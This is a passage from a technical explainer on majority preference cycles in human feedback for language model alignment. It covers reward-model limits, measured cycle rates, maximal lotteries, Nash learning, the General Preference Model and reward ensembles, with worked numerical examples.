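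A richer representation can expose more cycles in this way because a coarse one averages them out. If every response has the same representation, every contest looks like a tie. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the log-odds total around loops of three. They show that the same split applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

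They conclude that the best representation may be one of intermediate size, but that conclusion needs qualifying. If a larger representation only adds distinctions, as their theory assumes, it still allows every reward the smaller one did, so the lowest achievable excess loss cannot increase. In the example, it falls slightly, from 0.016 to 0.015. More detail changes the source of the error, but it should not make a perfectly fitted reward model worse on the data it was fitted to.

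Dong and colleagues' experiments use three collections of human preferences: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). Only MT-Bench is language-model data. They represented the items with small pretrained sentence encoders and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions on Jester and Sushi, while for MT-Bench they say only that it may be. Under their own assumption, an exact fit should rule out such a minimum, so the rise in the total after it may reflect incomplete fitting.

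The rising agreement cost is not direct evidence of majority cycles, either, because any loop whose log-odds don't sum to zero contributes to it, even if its majorities are consistent. Xing notes that sampling noise alone produces nonzero sums, and a finer representation leaves fewer judgments to average over in each comparison.

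## How common cycles are and how training methods treat them

A reward model's trouble with cycles matters more if annotators' majority preferences often form them. Theoretical estimates of how often they do vary widely with their assumptions, and the available measurements use small groups of annotators.

### What random models predict

Six fractions, one for each possible ranking, describe a population's preferences over three responses. Liu and colleagues sampled sets of six fractions at random and found that about 6% produce a majority cycle. The 6% is a share of possible populations, and there is no reason to expect real populations to be spread evenly among them.

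They also prove that if every annotator picks a ranking at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. For example, three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a 1 in 18 chance. If 99 responses are divided into 33 groups of three, each group has an independent 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle. The probability that no group contains one is (17/18)^33, or about 15%, so the chance of a cycle somewhere among the 99 responses is at least about 85%.

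Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which responses have unequal weights. Each annotator ranks the responses by repeatedly choosing one of those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. The chance of a cycle still approaches one, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will very probably fail to capture human preferences.

That conclusion holds for small panels of annotators but not for the population they come from. In the Luce model, a random annotator prefers x to y with probability

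λ(x) / (λ(x) + λ(y)),

where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the reward. A majority of the whole population therefore always prefers the response with the larger weight, and when the weights differ there are no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from sampling too few people. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, three annotators produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, but 101 annotators do so less than 0.1% of the time. In the theorem, the number of responses grows while the number of annotators stays fixed, so more and more contests are too close for the panel to settle reliably.

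### What people's judgments show

To measure the rate directly, several people have to judge every pair in the same set of responses. The closest human data concern images. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had professional designers compare images from four AI models on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. For each criterion, five designers judged all six pairs of images for each of 80 prompts. Zhu and colleagues also drew groups of five people and four items from older datasets for comparison:

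| What five people ranked | Sets of four with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| Graphic designs (TASTE) | 6.2% to 15.0%, depending on the criterion |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| Movies (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Anything, if they rank at random | 21.1% |

Across all nine criteria, the designers' majorities formed a cycle in 84 of 720 cases, or about 12%. Zhu and colleagues report no cycles in the individual designers' data, so the majority cycles come from disagreement among people with consistent rankings, as in McGarvey's theorem.

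These cycles are fragile, however. If five people have consistent rankings, each can support at most two of a cycle's three links, so the links have at most 10 votes between them. Each link needs at least three votes, so at least two links must be 3-to-2 splits, which a single changed vote would reverse. Nearly half of all contests in TASTE ended 3 to 2. The designers judged each set only once, so the data cannot show whether the same cycles would appear again.

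Zhu and colleagues interpret the low cycle rates as evidence of a weak shared ranking with individual noise. They argue that the data rule out factions with incompatible tastes, because such factions would produce more cycles than random rankings do. That conclusion is too strong, since two factions with exactly opposite rankings never produce a cycle.

Text datasets with several annotators per pair tend to have too few pairs per prompt to show cycles, which need at least three. In the versions that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries average about two pairs per prompt. PersonalLLM has about 25, but its ten "annotators" are scoring models. None of these datasets gives a reliable estimate of how often majority cycles occur in people's judgments of text.

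Datasets with one label per pair can't reliably show how common cycles are, since one label is weak evidence of a majority. Distinguishing a 54% majority, the narrowest in the earlier example with 100 annotators, from a tie takes about 600 labels. Elections have enough voters, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data. But elections have few candidates, while language models have few annotators and an almost unlimited supply of responses, so the rate of cycles in elections is a poor guide to the rate in human feedback.

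### Noise or disagreement

Researchers disagree about how to treat cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats them as random errors to remove. In its data, AI judges compared every pair among four responses to each prompt in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The judges produced cycles on between 5% and 9% of prompts (5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2). Similarly, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) uses the rate of cycles to measure an AI judge's inconsistency.

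The method in *Voting with the Graph* looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of the judge's verdicts as possible. It then discards those verdicts and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 52.0 for the best alternative and 49.1 before training. The method came first on five of seven measures with both this model and an 8-billion-parameter one, but many of its leads were about the size of the reported uncertainty.

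Treating cycles as errors makes sense for a single judge, whose cycles cannot come from disagreement between people, but it is much less convincing for a majority cycle. The noise model assumes that a true ranking exists, so it cannot be evidence that one does. If three responses form a cycle and there are no other verdicts, the method has no principled way to choose which verdict to discard. Dropping "C over A" gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1, while dropping "A over B" puts B first.

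By contrast, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* treats a split vote as information that training should preserve. The majority in its data averages 63% of the votes on MultiPref, 74% on HelpSteer2 and 84% on the Reddit summaries. The study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 described earlier suggests that much of this disagreement is real, but does not show how often the disagreement is cyclic.

Having more people judge the same pairs could show whether a particular cycle comes from noise, in which case it should disappear, or from lasting differences in taste, in which case it should remain.

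### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

If every response loses to some other response, a model can mix several of them instead of always giving the same one. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose that developers aim for the maximal lottery, a mixture that no other mixture beats on average.

In the example with 100 annotators, A beats B by 32 votes, B beats C by 8 and C beats A by 12. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. No mixture of only one or two of them works, because one of the three responses always beats it. A mixture also ties with itself, so if no response beats it, every response it contains must tie with it exactly:

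- Against A: 12c − 32b = 0
- Against B: 32a − 8c = 0
- Against C: 8b − 12a = 0

These equations give a : b : c = 8 : 12 : 32, which is the mixture of about 15% A, 23% B and 62% C given earlier. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the highest probability because the margin between A and B is the largest.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to train a language model toward this mixture. Developers first train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates what share of people would prefer the first. They then train the language model against an opponent, with each side trying to write the responses that the preference model favors. In symbols, the goal is

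max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where π and π′ are policies, meaning probability distributions over responses. At the solution, no other policy wins more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalize drift from the starting model, which moves the result away from the exact lottery.

The lottery depends only on the margin of each contest, so unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, it doesn't change when some pairs are compared more often than others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also note that adding paraphrases of a response splits its probability among the versions without changing the probabilities of other responses.

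Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning settles on one response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. A 51% majority in each contest is enough, and the output then doesn't reflect the preferences of the other 49%. They still argue that Nash learning will usually preserve minority preferences, because under their random models a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. The chance falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n with many. This argument has the same weakness as their result on cycles. In a large population that follows the Luce model with unequal weights, the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner, so Nash learning would always choose it.

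Randomizing also has drawbacks. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, which may be fine for a poem but is harder to defend for medical advice. In the example, the model gives B 23% of the time, although 66% of people prefer A to B. The lottery also wins exactly 50% of comparisons against a randomly drawn response, while always answering A would win 53.3%.

The mixture can also be sensitive to small errors. If B's share against C is 51% instead of 54%, the lottery becomes 4% A, 26% B and 70% C. If that share is 49%, C is a Condorcet winner and gets 100%. A two-point error in the preference model can therefore determine whether the language model ever gives answer B.

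### Models that can represent a cycle

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. The simplest such model takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. However, comparing every pair of n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 runs, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the smallest version, each response is a point (x, y), and the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are

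x₁y₂ − y₁x₂.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order no longer affects the predicted preference. If every response has y = 1, the formula reduces to x₁ − x₂, which is the Bradley–Terry model with x as the reward. But if A, B and C are evenly spaced counterclockwise around a circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On a circle of radius 1, the model gives each of these wins a probability of about 70%. This exceeds the two-thirds limit for people with consistent rankings, so the model can represent patterns that no such group could produce. With enough numbers per response, it can represent any set of pairwise shares.

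To test this, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings of responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. The Bradley–Terry model was bound to fall short because it ranks responses, and no ranking can match every comparison in a cycle. The test shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but the cycles were artificial.

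The results on ordinary data are mixed. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, the best version of the General Preference Model scored 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Using the General Preference Model to train a language model raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark but also made responses longer. After correcting for length, it did worse than Bradley–Terry in 10 of 12 comparisons.

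Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a further limitation. With only two numbers per response, no response can beat every member of a cycle, because the cycle's points surround the center and some of them are always on the wrong side. More numbers help, but for any fixed amount there is a cycle complicated enough to cause the same problem. Their model therefore adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part:

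log-odds of 1 over 2 = r(1) − r(2) + cyclic part.

The 100-annotator example shows how such a split works. The log-odds around the cycle are 0.66, 0.16 and 0.24. Rewards of 0.14 for A, −0.17 for B and 0.03 for C, which are close to those of the Bradley–Terry fit, explain part of these values. The remainder is 0.35 on every link, which no set of rewards can produce.

On RewardBench 2, which asks for the best of four responses, the combined model scored 57.6% with the 2-billion-parameter base, compared with 56.4% for the General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the 8-billion-parameter base, the combined model scored 71.0% and the other two each scored 70.1%. These gains are small, and a benchmark with known correct answers doesn't test whether human majorities are cyclic. The size of the learned cyclic part doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are, either. Huang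 and colleagues found that the theoretical condition for cleanly separating the cyclic part from the ordinary ranking did not hold in their trained model, so the cyclic part may also include some of the ranking.

### Ensembles of reward functions

Another option is to use several ordinary reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* trains a weighted set of them so that the weighted fraction scoring one response above another matches the fraction of annotators who prefer that response. Each reward function ranks the responses consistently, but together they can reproduce a majority cycle, as the voters do in McGarvey's construction.

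Four reward functions are enough to reproduce the 100-annotator example exactly:

| Order of rewards | Weight |
|---|---|
| ABC | 20% |
| BCA | 34% |
| CAB | 22% |
| ACB | 24% |

The functions that put A above B have a total weight of 66%, those that put B above C have 54%, and those that put C above A have 56%.

If annotators have consistent rankings, a perfect ensemble always exists, because their own preferences form one. However, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* proves that no efficient algorithm can find one in general unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with all the majority shares known. The proof cites McGarvey's theorem by name, which appears to be unusual in the alignment literature. It uses McGarvey pairs to show that every small change from an all-way tie is achievable by some mix of rankings. An efficient way to recognize achievable shares would then yield an efficient way to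 find the ranking that contradicts the fewest results in a tournament, which is NP-hard.

An approximate ensemble can be much smaller than the group of annotators. Estimating each share from k randomly chosen annotators, as in an opinion poll, gives an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward functions are enough to keep the typical error within 10 percentage points.

The researchers trained up to eight reward models in sequence, each on the errors left by the previous ones. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single reward that counts as a vote for the higher-scoring response. That comparison is easy to win, since a single Bradley–Terry model can also express a 63% preference through a small difference in rewards. The main advantage of an ensemble should appear on cycles, which datasets with about two pairs per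 prompt can't test.

Developers can use the ensemble by training one language model for each reward function, then showing users several answers, letting users choose a model, or picking a model at random according to the weights. With random choice and the four functions above, users would see A 44% of the time if each model gave the response its reward function scores highest. An ensemble that copied the annotators' rankings would show A only 36% of the time, because 36 of the 100 annotators rank A first. Both ensembles match every pairwise share, so developers cannot tell from pairwise comparisons alone which one better reflects people's first choices.
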